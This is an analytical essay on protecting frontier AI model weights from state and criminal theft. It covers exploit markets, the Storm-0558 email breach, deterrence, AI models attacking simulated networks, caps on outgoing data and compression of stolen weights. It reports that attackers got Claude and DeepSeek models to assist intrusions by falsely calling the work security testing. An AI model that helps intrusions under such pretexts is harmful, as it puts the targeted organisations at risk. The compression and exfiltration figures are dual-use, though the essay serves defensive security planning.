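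But demand could explain much of the increase. ForkLog reports that richer brokers entered the market just as Apple and Google began updating their software faster, which shortened the life of exploits. The head of Operation Zero said his company's offers might be temporary and depended heavily on what was available, according to Cyber Security News. Apple now competes for the same discoveries. In October 2025, it doubled its top reward for reporting a flaw to $2 million (Schneier, 2025, *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*).

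Bi.Zone found that prices for tools to hack corporate equipment held steady, which suggests that hardening pushed up prices for phone-hacking tools. If demand for hacking tools in general fully explained the increase, prices for the corporate tools should have risen too. The comparison is rough, because the two markets have different customers and Bi.Zone covered fewer years.

A defender can therefore probably make a product several times more expensive to attack, but even the highest prices are small for a government that values a model in the billions.

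### The 2023 theft of US officials' email

The breach that Amodei used as an example of what happens to valuable targets is unusually well documented. In 2023 a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, describes the operation from preparation to clean-up.

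Microsoft's email service lets users in when their software presents a token, a piece of data that Microsoft has signed with a secret key. Storm-0558 obtained one of these keys, so it could forge tokens for other people's accounts. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for company and government accounts too. The group could therefore read essentially any mailbox on the service.

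Nobody knows how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft suspects a connection to a 2021 break-in. The group had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company that Microsoft then bought. Microsoft gave the engineer access to its corporate network, and the group used the device to get in. Microsoft found no direct evidence that the group took the key at that point.

The group began reading mail by 15 May 2023. A month later, the US State Department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes through an alert its analysts had written, which used a detailed log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence. Few other victims had that log, and Microsoft had not detected the intrusion. By then the group had reached many other accounts, and Microsoft eventually counted 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts affected.

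Storm-0558 lost a great deal of access when it was discovered. Microsoft disabled the key and cancelled the forged tokens by the end of June. US investigators obtained a copy of a server that the group had rented, and Microsoft acquired the software the group used to forge tokens. The stolen key also helped Microsoft trace what the hackers had done. Microsoft no longer used the key for anything, so every new token signed with it had to be a forgery.

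But the group kept what it had already taken, including about 60,000 emails from the State Department. It also kept its people and its knowledge of Microsoft's systems. Since Microsoft could not work out how the key had leaked, the board thought the group might have taken other keys. Almost as soon as the stolen key stopped working, Microsoft saw the hackers trying to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing, or tricking people into giving up their passwords.

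The group had been publicly exposed before and kept operating. Researchers have tracked it for more than 20 years, and the board reports links to a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA.

Microsoft told the board that Storm-0558 had once used more sophisticated hidden networks. It believed an earlier disruption had forced the group onto simpler infrastructure, which investigators could identify more easily once they knew about the attack. Microsoft also thought the hackers had deliberately limited the number of mailboxes they opened to reduce the risk of getting caught. These are Microsoft's interpretations, and the company had reasons to present its past efforts as useful. If they are correct, the group was responding to the risk of discovery even when it had access to almost everything.

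The attack is also weak evidence about strong security. The board called it preventable and found that other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, board member Joyce (2024) credits Microsoft with significant efforts to improve since then, so the next attack should be harder.

### Why weights differ from email

A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once. A spy who reads an official's email, by contrast, wants to keep reading it, and loses all future messages when the defender closes the account.

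Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. In that time, a thief sending out data at ten megabits per second could have copied a one-terabyte model more than four times. Discovery would have come too late to protect that model, and ending the thief's access would have prevented only later thefts.

Those future thefts are still worth a lot if models improve quickly. Suppose a developer releases a better model every six months, and a state needs a year to build access. If nobody notices the intruders for three years, they can take every new model in that time with a single operation. If the developer discovers each theft immediately and shuts the intruders out, the state can steal only one model a year and needs a new operation for each. It would still get half of the models, but at a much higher cost. Losing access therefore hurts a state more when it wants to keep up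 with a developer than when it wants one particular model.

### What happens after exposure

Security scholars distinguish deterrence by denial, convincing an attacker that an attack will fail, from deterrence by punishment, convincing the attacker that it will suffer afterwards. Most of the public record concerns punishment, and the main US tool has been criminal charges. The United States first indicted foreign military hackers in 2014 and has since charged military and intelligence personnel from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Machtiger, *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors*, 2022). By mid-2019 there had been 39 indictments of absent foreign hackers, 14 of them against people working for states, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Are indictments in absentia an effective deterrent for cyber attacks* (2019).

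The defendants rarely appear in an American court, but officials have claimed that charges deter. In 2018 the deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, announced charges and sanctions against Iranians whom he accused of stealing from hundreds of universities, and said the case would deter similar crimes by others (Nextgov, *The Big Message in the Iranian Cyber Indictments*, 2018). Security experts interviewed for TechTarget's *Nation-state hacker indictments* a few years later said that indictments had not reduced attacks, though some thought they made life harder for the groups involved.

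The Carnegie Endowment (2019) found that charges had occasionally led to arrests and might discourage individual hackers from working for certain states, but that their main use was to tell the public how an operation worked. A hacker who wants to travel or work abroad has something to lose from being charged, even if the government that employs them does not. Charges could therefore make it slightly harder for a state to recruit skilled people, who are scarce.

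Sanctions have a similar weakness when they target the hackers themselves, who may have no money or business abroad. Help Net Security's *Sanctions won’t stop cyberattacks, but they can still “bite”* reports that sanctions work best against the companies that supply hackers with hosting, technology and payment services, and as part of a larger plan. A government can also expel diplomats. Expulsion does more practical damage if some are intelligence officers, because it removes people who recruit and manage agents.

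China's behaviour in 2015 is the best case for deterrence by punishment. The United States threatened sanctions over commercial hacking shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington. China arrested some hackers on a list from the US government, and the two countries reached an understanding on cyber espionage. The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Indictments* gives earlier indictments some credit for this pressure, but says a few quiet months were not evidence of lasting change. China may also have reorganised its hacking rather than stopped it. According to a *Washington Post* article from late that year, cited in *Attribution by Indictment*, China had shifted commercial hacking from its military to a civilian agency.

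In the 2015 case, the threat of sanctions had its effect before the United States imposed any. *Fighting cyber attacks with sanctions* examines only cases in which governments imposed sanctions, so it would leave out a threat that worked. A study of this kind is likely to make punishment look weaker than it is. FDD's *Washington Uses Sanctions and Indictments Inconsistently When Combating Malicious Cyber Activity* (2020) found that the United States treated its four main adversaries differently, and warned that this might weaken deterrence. This inconsistency also makes it hard to tell whether punishment fails because states do not fear it or because they do not expect it.

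There is even less evidence about denial, because an attack that a state never attempts leaves no trace. One small piece of evidence is that Storm-0558 switched to a cruder method and kept the same goal after Microsoft took away its key.

### The case that a top state will pay anyway

A sceptic can build a strong argument from this record, because states have repeatedly accepted these losses. Storm-0558 lost tools and infrastructure over two decades but kept coming back, and no punishment has clearly stopped a major state from spying for long. According to the same inquiry, a different state later got into the email of Microsoft's leadership, so the publicity around the first attack did not deter others.

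The financial cost is trivial too. In the invented example from earlier, a top state valued the weights at $5 billion. Ten phone exploits at $9 million each would cost it $90 million, less than 2% of that value. If the state already has a stockpile of exploits, it may not have to buy any.

Scarcity is a weaker obstacle than it seems, because a state can make room for a new operation by dropping its least important one. If it can run five top-priority operations and ranks stealing a frontier model first, the theft displaces only the operation that would have been fifth. If its leaders come to see AI as the decisive technology of the century, they can move a whole team from other work and accept the loss of almost any tool.

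Exposure might not deter such a state much either. A government that expects a stolen model to transform its economy and armed forces will not give it up to protect a few officers from indictment. Sanctions could hurt more, but a rival may already face restrictions on the chips it most wants, which leaves the United States with less to threaten.

I find no good answer to this argument if the question is whether ordinary costs would stop a top state from attempting one very valuable theft.

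 Nothing in the public record suggests that they would.

### What the costs still achieve

If a state drops its fifth-ranked operation to steal a model, the intended victim of that operation benefits, whether it is a power company, a ministry or another AI developer. The developer that paid to secure the model gets none of this benefit, which is one reason companies may spend too little on security.

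As the number of worthwhile AI targets grows, a state also has to give up more valuable operations to attack them. A state that wants the current models of four developers, and their better models later, may have to give up its second and third priorities as well as its fifth. Strong security at all four could force it to choose among them, but if any one had weak security, the state could save its best teams for the others.

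Even late detection is useful. The State Department's alert did not recover the 60,000 emails, but it ended an operation that could have reached almost any mailbox on the service. A developer that notices intruders before they have copied the whole file can still stop the theft. If it notices afterwards, it can close the route they used before the next model is ready and tell its government that a rival has this one. The government can then stop planning around a lead it no longer has and start protecting the systems that the stolen model might help to attack.

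None of this happens unless someone is monitoring for intrusions. The US Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft a week after the State Department found the intrusion, and it could not examine the earlier activity because it had not bought the detailed logs. A developer that spends heavily on barriers but little on monitoring would make theft harder without getting much warning of it.

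The costs therefore seem more likely to affect how many models a top state steals, how quickly it steals them, and what else it gives up to do so, than whether it tries at all. This supports a modest version of the cost-raising argument, but it offers little reassurance to a developer with a single model that would be disastrous in a rival's hands.

### Records that could decide the matter

Intelligence agencies hold the most useful evidence. US planners know from their own operations how often they have dropped a target because they lacked a team or did not want to risk a tool. If they often turned down valuable targets for those reasons, rivals probably do too. If they always found the resources for their top few targets, the sceptic would be right about any model that ranks that high. An agency could share a summary with developers without naming the targets.

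Defenders could measure how much a group loses when its access is detected by recording how long it takes to get back into the same victim's systems, and whether its tools are better or worse when it does. If expelled groups returned within weeks, that would support the sceptic, while gaps of a year or more would mean that detection can protect several generations of a model. Investigators would have to compare victims that rebuilt their systems with victims that only changed passwords, and they would still miss any group that returned unnoticed.

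Better price data would also help. Researchers would need actual sale prices for exploits of one product before and after its maker added a major protection, and prices over the same months for exploits of a similar product that did not change. If only the first product's exploits jumped in price, the new protection would be the likely cause. Brokers have little reason to publish their sales, but governments that buy from them could compile the figures.

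A fair test of whether punishment works would count threats as well as penalties and record what each state did in the following years. It would also have to distinguish a real drop in hacking from a shift of the hacking to a stealthier agency, which may have happened in China after 2015.

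## Whether AI-driven hacking makes cost-raising obsolete

The cost-raising argument assumes that few people can carry out a skilled attack. Imperfect security keeps out criminal groups because they lack experts, and it limits top states because they have a limited number of teams. If an AI model can do the experts' work for a few hundred dollars, both limits weaken.

### What the tests have measured

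The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models by having them attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to get from a first foothold to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

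A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had doubled its success rate and finished a second range, Cooling Tower, for the first time. AISI then built harder ranges and published results for the hardest in December.

| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 |
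| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is a test range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger protections than The Last Ones and that its builders did not plant a way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its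 median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Those prices are hard to reconcile with RAND's attacker classes, which are based on the assumption that skill and money go together. An OC2 attacker, a lone professional with up to $10,000, could pay for 59 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median price. If the result carried over to real networks, such a person could attempt break-ins that once needed a team.

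AISI also measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of almost threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months.

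The exact rate is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not use them to measure the limit of the model's ability.

### What a simulated network leaves out

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits of the test. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal services from a better position than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services.

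Active defenders could make a large difference, depending on how fast the attack is. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has an independent 10% chance each hour of noticing and stopping the intruder. GPT-6 Astra's median run would have about a 1% chance of finishing, compared with about 20% for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run and about 57% for its fastest run. A team that checks alerts only the next morning would often be too late.

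The models' task was also easier than stealing weights, because they had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network but did not have to move a huge file out of it. Faster hacking does not increase the amount of data a network connection can carry, so a hardware limit on outgoing data would slow an AI attacker as much as a human one, unless the AI found a way around the limit.

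AISI disabled the models' safeguards for the test, so the results are a poor guide to what a customer could do with the public versions. They are a better guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights, because the thief could remove the safeguards too.

Some of the test's limits probably made the models look weaker than they are. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026), a French-language agency report, says that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve their performance, and that AISI regards the result as a minimum. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security agency, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) that many real companies may also have weaker security than the simulated one. But he also said that the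 test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

### Attacks on real organisations

Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The hackers got Claude to help by falsely describing the work as routine security testing. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the work that human hackers would normally do, although it sometimes made up passwords, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025).

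The estimate is Anthropic's own, and the company did not name the victims. It could detect the campaign because the hackers were using its service. If they had run a stolen copy or an open-weight model on their own machines, Anthropic would have had nothing to monitor.

Hackers no longer have to build their own AI hacking systems. In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program that lets a user set a goal and directs AI models to plan and carry out an attack. The developer said it was for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

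In an alert dated 13 November, the FBI said that ARTEX let people with little technical skill automate several stages of an intrusion. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that one campaign against South Korean financial institutions led to the theft of about 67,000 people's personal data.

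States use it too. Microsoft attributed an October attack on customers of ConnectWise, a cloud backup provider, to a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' systems. According to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), most of these attempts failed, but the group gained lasting privileged access at many organisations. Microsoft did not say how many.

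An attacker who will settle for any victim can accept a low success rate and try thousands of targets. That approach helps much less with stealing frontier weights, because only a few companies have them.

The evidence is less complete for the November breach of US intelligence agencies. Volz, Pager and Barnes, in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*, reported that hackers had reached a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse public information. Officials believed the hackers had used ARTEX, according to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026), a summary of reports by several major outlets. Sources told Volz that early clues pointed to China. According to Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026), investigators had not publicly confirmed who was responsible or whether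 the hackers had taken any data.

The breach did not reach classified systems, which generally have no internet connection. This supports isolating the machines that hold weights, but only weakly, because the hackers may never have tried to reach the classified systems.

None of these campaigns is known to have involved stealing model weights. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC found that the autonomous attacks it had recorded since September exploited only old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords. A developer at SL1 or SL2 should already have fixed most of these weaknesses. The campaigns are therefore evidence that AI makes neglected systems easier to attack, but we can tell little from them about how well SL3 or SL4 would hold up.

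### AI attackers are fast but noisy

The group that attacked ConnectWise's customers also produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins in another campaign against eight organisations. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that ARTEX does nothing by default to hide its activity, and that the NCSC thinks attack tools of this kind generally sacrifice stealth for speed.

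AI agents used by unrelated attackers can also share habits that expose those attackers. Hackaday (2026) describes how the security companies Okta and Permiso tested four attack tools, including ARTEX. All four chose the same disposable email service without being told to, so a burst of new accounts from that service can warn a company of a coming attack. In another case, an attacker's AI tool identified itself by name and sent its progress reports to a public web address, where researchers could read some of them.

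This noise raises d, the chance of exposure in the attacker's decision rule. Exposure may not matter to a criminal in a country that will not arrest them, but an intelligence service that wants to return for the next model has more to lose. It may therefore keep using human experts for the parts of an operation where avoiding detection matters most. The advantage to defenders may not last, since developers could build quieter tools, as the NCSC expects.

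Nobody knows what share of attacks now involves AI. The security company Sophos reports in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that proving AI was used in an attack remains difficult. In one unusual case, the attackers left their development tools on a device that Sophos could examine.

### Finding flaws, fixing them and installing the fixes

Defenders can use the same models to search their own systems. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems and detect threats. By May 2026, AISI was reporting that defenders had made significant advances in using recent models to find flaws.

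Finding a flaw protects no one until the software's maker writes a fix and users install it. Sophos reports that attackers exploited one flaw in 2026 within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration of it, and another within 36 hours. An organisation that took two weeks to install a fix for the first would have been exposed to a known attack for about 13 days. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days.

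Working that quickly has drawbacks. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in November that institutions were taking systems offline to repair flaws and upgrade old technology, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach*. A hurried fix can also be incomplete. Hackaday describes how researchers found that an earlier repair to PHP, a programming language that many websites use, had left part of the problem in place.

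A frontier developer has two advantages over most organisations. It can use a new model to find vulnerabilities in its own code before outsiders can use that model, and it can install fixes on its own servers without waiting for millions of users to update. But it still depends on other companies to fix flaws in their chips, network equipment and software.

AI-assisted repair could also deplete states' stockpiles of zero-days. At the slow rate of discovery that Ablon and Bogart found in their older data, a state with ten zero-days would still have about nine after two years. If defenders using AI found half of them each year, the state would have only two or three left. But the state could also use AI to find replacements, and might do so faster than it lost the old ones.

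Google's analysts saw attackers use more new zero-days each month in 2026 than in 2025, so the figures so far do not show defenders getting ahead. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but a large fall would have been more consistent with defenders fixing flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

### Three outcomes for the attacker's decision

The decision rule compares an attacker's expected gain, p × V, with the full cost of the attempt, C + O + d × L. The table applies this rule to the same three imaginary attackers as before, starting from the stronger security that deterred the criminal group and the mid-tier state. All figures are invented, and the value of the weights stays constant.

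| Effect of AI | Criminal group | Mid-tier state | Top state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gain $0.4 million, cost $10 million: no attack | Gain $30 million, cost $60 million: no attack | Gain $3.5 billion, cost $300 million: attack |
| Attack gets cheaper for everyone | Gain $2 million, cost $1 million: attack | Gain $80 million, cost $20 million: attack | Gain $4.5 billion, cost $100 million: attack |
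| Defence gains more than attack | Gain $0.1 million, cost $10 million: no attack | Gain $10 million, cost $80 million: no attack | Gain $2 billion, cost $500 million: attack |
| Zero-days become plentiful, but people and physical access stay scarce | Gain $0.6 million, cost $6 million: no attack | Gain $40 million, cost $45 million: no attack | Gain $3.75 billion, cost $250 million: attack |

**Attacks get cheaper for everyone.** Here the criminal group's chance of success (p) rises from 2% to 10%, while the direct cost of the attempt (C) collapses, so cost no longer keeps weaker attackers out. For a top state, the change in O, the value of what its experts could have done elsewhere, matters more. If software does most of their work, the state can attack all four developers at once instead of choosing between them. Raising costs would then lose much of its remaining effect against such a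 state.

The price of the Zero Energy runs and the FBI's account of unskilled attackers support this outcome, but neither shows a cheap attack succeeding against a well-defended target that people are monitoring.

**Defence gains more than attack.** In this case, developers use AI to close flaws and spot intruders faster than attackers can adapt, so p falls for everyone. Haigh believes that the tools and standards needed to protect the UK from AI-powered attacks already exist, and that organisations mainly need to apply them more urgently. Zero Energy offers some support, since its defences stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time. Hardening can evidently stop attackers with weaker models, as it used to stop attackers with less skill. But the newer models got through, so a developer would have to keep strengthening its defences.

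AI makes zero-days plentiful and digital break-ins easier, but human help and physical access stay scarce. Suppose a theft requires a digital break-in, which has a 30% chance of success, followed by help from someone who can enter a guarded room, which has a 5% chance. The theft succeeds 1.5% of the time. If AI raises the chance of a break-in to 95%, the theft still succeeds less than 5% of the time. If a thief could reach the weights over the network alone, the same improvement would raise the chance of theft from 30% to 95%.

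RAND's scores give this outcome some support, because getting an agent hired and evading physical access controls were among the attacks on which top states had the greatest advantage. The evidence on AI hardly tests it, because AISI's ranges contain no employees to bribe or doors to guard. AI could also help attackers deceive staff, so the protection is strongest where a thief needs a person to do something in a particular place, and weaker where a convincing message is enough.

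For a developer that isolates its weights, the third outcome seems the most likely. For a developer at SL3, where much of the protection is still digital, cheaper attacks are the greater danger. In that case, AI doesn't make cost-raising obsolete, but it raises the level of security the developer needs to keep out the same criminal group. The measures slowest to install, such as hardware limits on outgoing data and guarded rooms, become more valuable because better hacking alone does not defeat them.

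AI may also raise V, the value of the weights, because a model that can break into hardened networks is itself a weapon. In the last row of the table, the mid-tier state is deterred by a margin of only $5 million. If the weights were worth twice as much to it, its expected gain would be $80 million and it would attack.

### How soon weaker attackers get the same tools

Criminals can benefit from AI without stealing a frontier model. ARTEX can connect to models from several companies. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reports that the FBI found attackers most often used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which showed no visible safeguards when users presented an attack as security testing.

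Open-weight models are catching up with closed ones in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks. On The Last Ones, a longer test, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI is more confident in the short-task comparison because it had many more short tasks.

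The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a range cost about $85 with the older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched its April performance between August and November 2026. An open model would match the Zero Energy result between April and July 2027, counting from AISI's report in December. That could happen sooner, because AISI measures the gap from a model's release and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra before that report. AISI warns that its estimate can't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that began with Mythos Preview, so these dates could also be too early.

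A developer that designs SL3 around today's criminals may therefore have less than a year before those criminals have much better tools. It can prepare by attacking its own systems with its strongest model, with the model's safeguards off and its security team on duty. A state that steals a frontier model would not have to wait for an open model to catch up, and could use the stolen copy to attack another developer.

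## How long security delays a thief, and what the delay is worth

How much a thief loses from a delay depends on how long the theft takes and how soon an equally good model becomes available without theft.

### Limits on outgoing data

A model's answers contain far less data than its weights, so a developer can cap the data leaving its servers without cutting off its customers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A service with a million such users would send out 30 gigabytes a day. If the developer capped outgoing data at that amount, stealing a one-terabyte model would take at least 33 days, even if the thief used the whole allowance and left none for customers.

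A thief who wants to stay unnoticed has to copy the weights more slowly. At 10 gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte file takes 100 days to copy. If the thief can compress the file to a tenth of its size, it takes 10 days.

A slow transfer also gives the defender more chances to notice it. If the chance of discovery is q each day, the probability that a T-day transfer goes unnoticed is (1 − q)^T. With a 1% daily chance of discovery, a thief has about a 37% chance of finishing a 100-day transfer unnoticed, but a 90% chance of finishing a 10-day one. With the 0.1% daily chance that Brown and colleagues assume, those figures are 90% and 99%. A data limit therefore protects a developer much better if someone is watching the traffic closely. The formula is crude because it uses the same q for every transfer speed, and a thief who sends data faster is probably easier to spot.

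A cap on outgoing data is less useful for a very large service. A hundred million users would receive three terabytes of text a day, so a one-terabyte model equals only eight hours of ordinary traffic. The developer also has to check that the data leaving its servers consists of answers. Sound and video make this harder. By the paper's estimates, adding half an hour each of audio and video would bring a user's daily data to more than a gigabyte, almost 40,000 times the amount for text alone. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on machines that send out only text and producing the images and sound elsewhere.

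A network limit can't stop a thief from carrying data out on a drive, which may also be faster than sending it over the internet. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives because uploading their training data could have taken months.

### How much compression helps the thief

Developers often compress their own models to half or a quarter of their original size to run them more cheaply. A thief can compress a model further, because the stolen copy only has to be good enough to repair with more training.

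Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models from the Qwen family, which started at 16 bits per parameter. They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Guessing gets about 25% of the answers right.

| Model | Bits per parameter after compression | Reduction in size | MMLU score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% | 56.5% |
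| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% | 56.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% | 56.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% | 70.5% |

At 1.15 bits per parameter, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though it works out to about 14-fold. The repair used only about 0.01% as much data as the model's original training.

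The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression. But it received only a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller one, so we can't tell whether it was harder to compress or just needed more repair training.

The evidence for compression of 100-fold or more is weaker. Brown and colleagues compressed Meta's Llama-3-70B 160-fold and found that the weights stayed numerically close to the originals. They did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions, and a model whose weights are close to the originals on average can still give much worse answers. They also found that larger models seemed easier to compress, but they judged this by numerical closeness too.

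The paper's claim that compression cuts the time for a theft from months to days assumes 32-fold compression of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. At 10 gigabytes a day, stealing that model would take 360 days uncompressed and 11 days compressed. It would take 26 days with 14-fold compression, which did little damage to the small model's quality. Weeks is therefore a better-supported estimate than days, and even that assumes that frontier models compress as well as a model roughly a thousand times smaller.

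Compression saves the thief less time if the developer already stores the weights at one byte per parameter. Compressing those weights to 1.15 bits per parameter makes the file only seven times smaller, so the one-terabyte model would take about two weeks to steal instead of 100 days. A developer still has to allow for compression when it sets a data limit, because if the full file would take two years to steal under that limit, the compressed one would take only about three and a half months.

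### Three defences against a compressed theft

Brown and colleagues first tried training a model so that its weights would be harder to compress. This made compression only 3–10% harder. If the compressed file grew by the same percentage, a ten-day theft would take at most one more day.

They also considered continually changing the weights without altering the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. A thief can largely undo these changes with mathematics. The researchers recovered one layer of a model easily, but relearning the whole model at once was much harder. They concluded that the defence was not enough by itself.

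The researchers favoured a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second on a data-centre chip, and they could still read the complete message after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. But that is only about a thousandth of the training they used to repair the smaller compressed model, and they did not test whether the watermark survives deliberate attempts to remove it, so it might not survive the kind of theft they warn about.

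A watermark doesn't delay a thief, but it can help a developer find out which site leaked the weights and close that route before the next theft. This requires someone to obtain the stolen weights and be able to examine them, which may never happen if an intelligence service keeps its copy secret.

### How soon an equal model arrives

The capability lag is the time until a model of equal ability is available without theft. For most thieves, it depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

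Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, Epoch reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight index points, since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. The margins of error for the two scores overlap widely, so the lag between any single pair of models is approximate.

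Open models are further behind in hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that gap at six to seven months.

80,000 Hours reports that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones. This is hard to reconcile with a four-month lag for open models, because Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open model in Epoch's May data, is Chinese, and China can't be further behind than one of its own models on the same tests at the same time. The two figures must reflect different tests or dates, and the difference between them gives some idea of how uncertain the lag is.

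Either figure could be too low. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, which would make a weaker model look closer to the frontier than it is. The lag is also usually measured from a model's release, but a thief may copy the model earlier. If a company used a model internally for two months before releasing it, a thief who copied it at the start of that period would have a head start of six months instead of four.

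The lag can also change. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that computing power alone would put China about 13 months behind, and says China makes up much of the difference by training on the outputs of American models. If American developers could stop this, China would have to wait longer for an equal model of its own, so stolen weights would be worth more to it.

### What a two-month delay is worth

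Suppose an equal model becomes available L months after the original, and a thief gets the weights in month t. The thief then has an advantage of L − t months, or no advantage if t is greater than L.

| Lag (L) | Theft in month 1 | Theft in month 3 | Theft in month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (open models) | 3 months | 1 month | None |
| 6.5 months (Chinese models) | 5.5 months | 3.5 months | 1.5 months |
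| 13 months (China on computing power alone) | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months |

Delaying the theft from month 1 to month 3 shortens the thief's advantage by two months. That is two-thirds of the advantage if the lag is four months, just over a third if it is six and a half, and a sixth if it is 13. The delay matters more to the thief's decision when the lag is shorter because there is less advantage left to gain.

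Delay can change the decision of the mid-tier state in the earlier invented example. It valued the weights at $200 million. If that is the value of a full four-month lead, each month is worth $50 million. Suppose better security raises the cost of an attempt to $60 million but leaves the chance of success at 60%. With three months of the lead left, an attempt would have an expected value of $90 million, which is more than it costs, so the state would attack. With one month left, the expected value would be only $30 million, so it would not.

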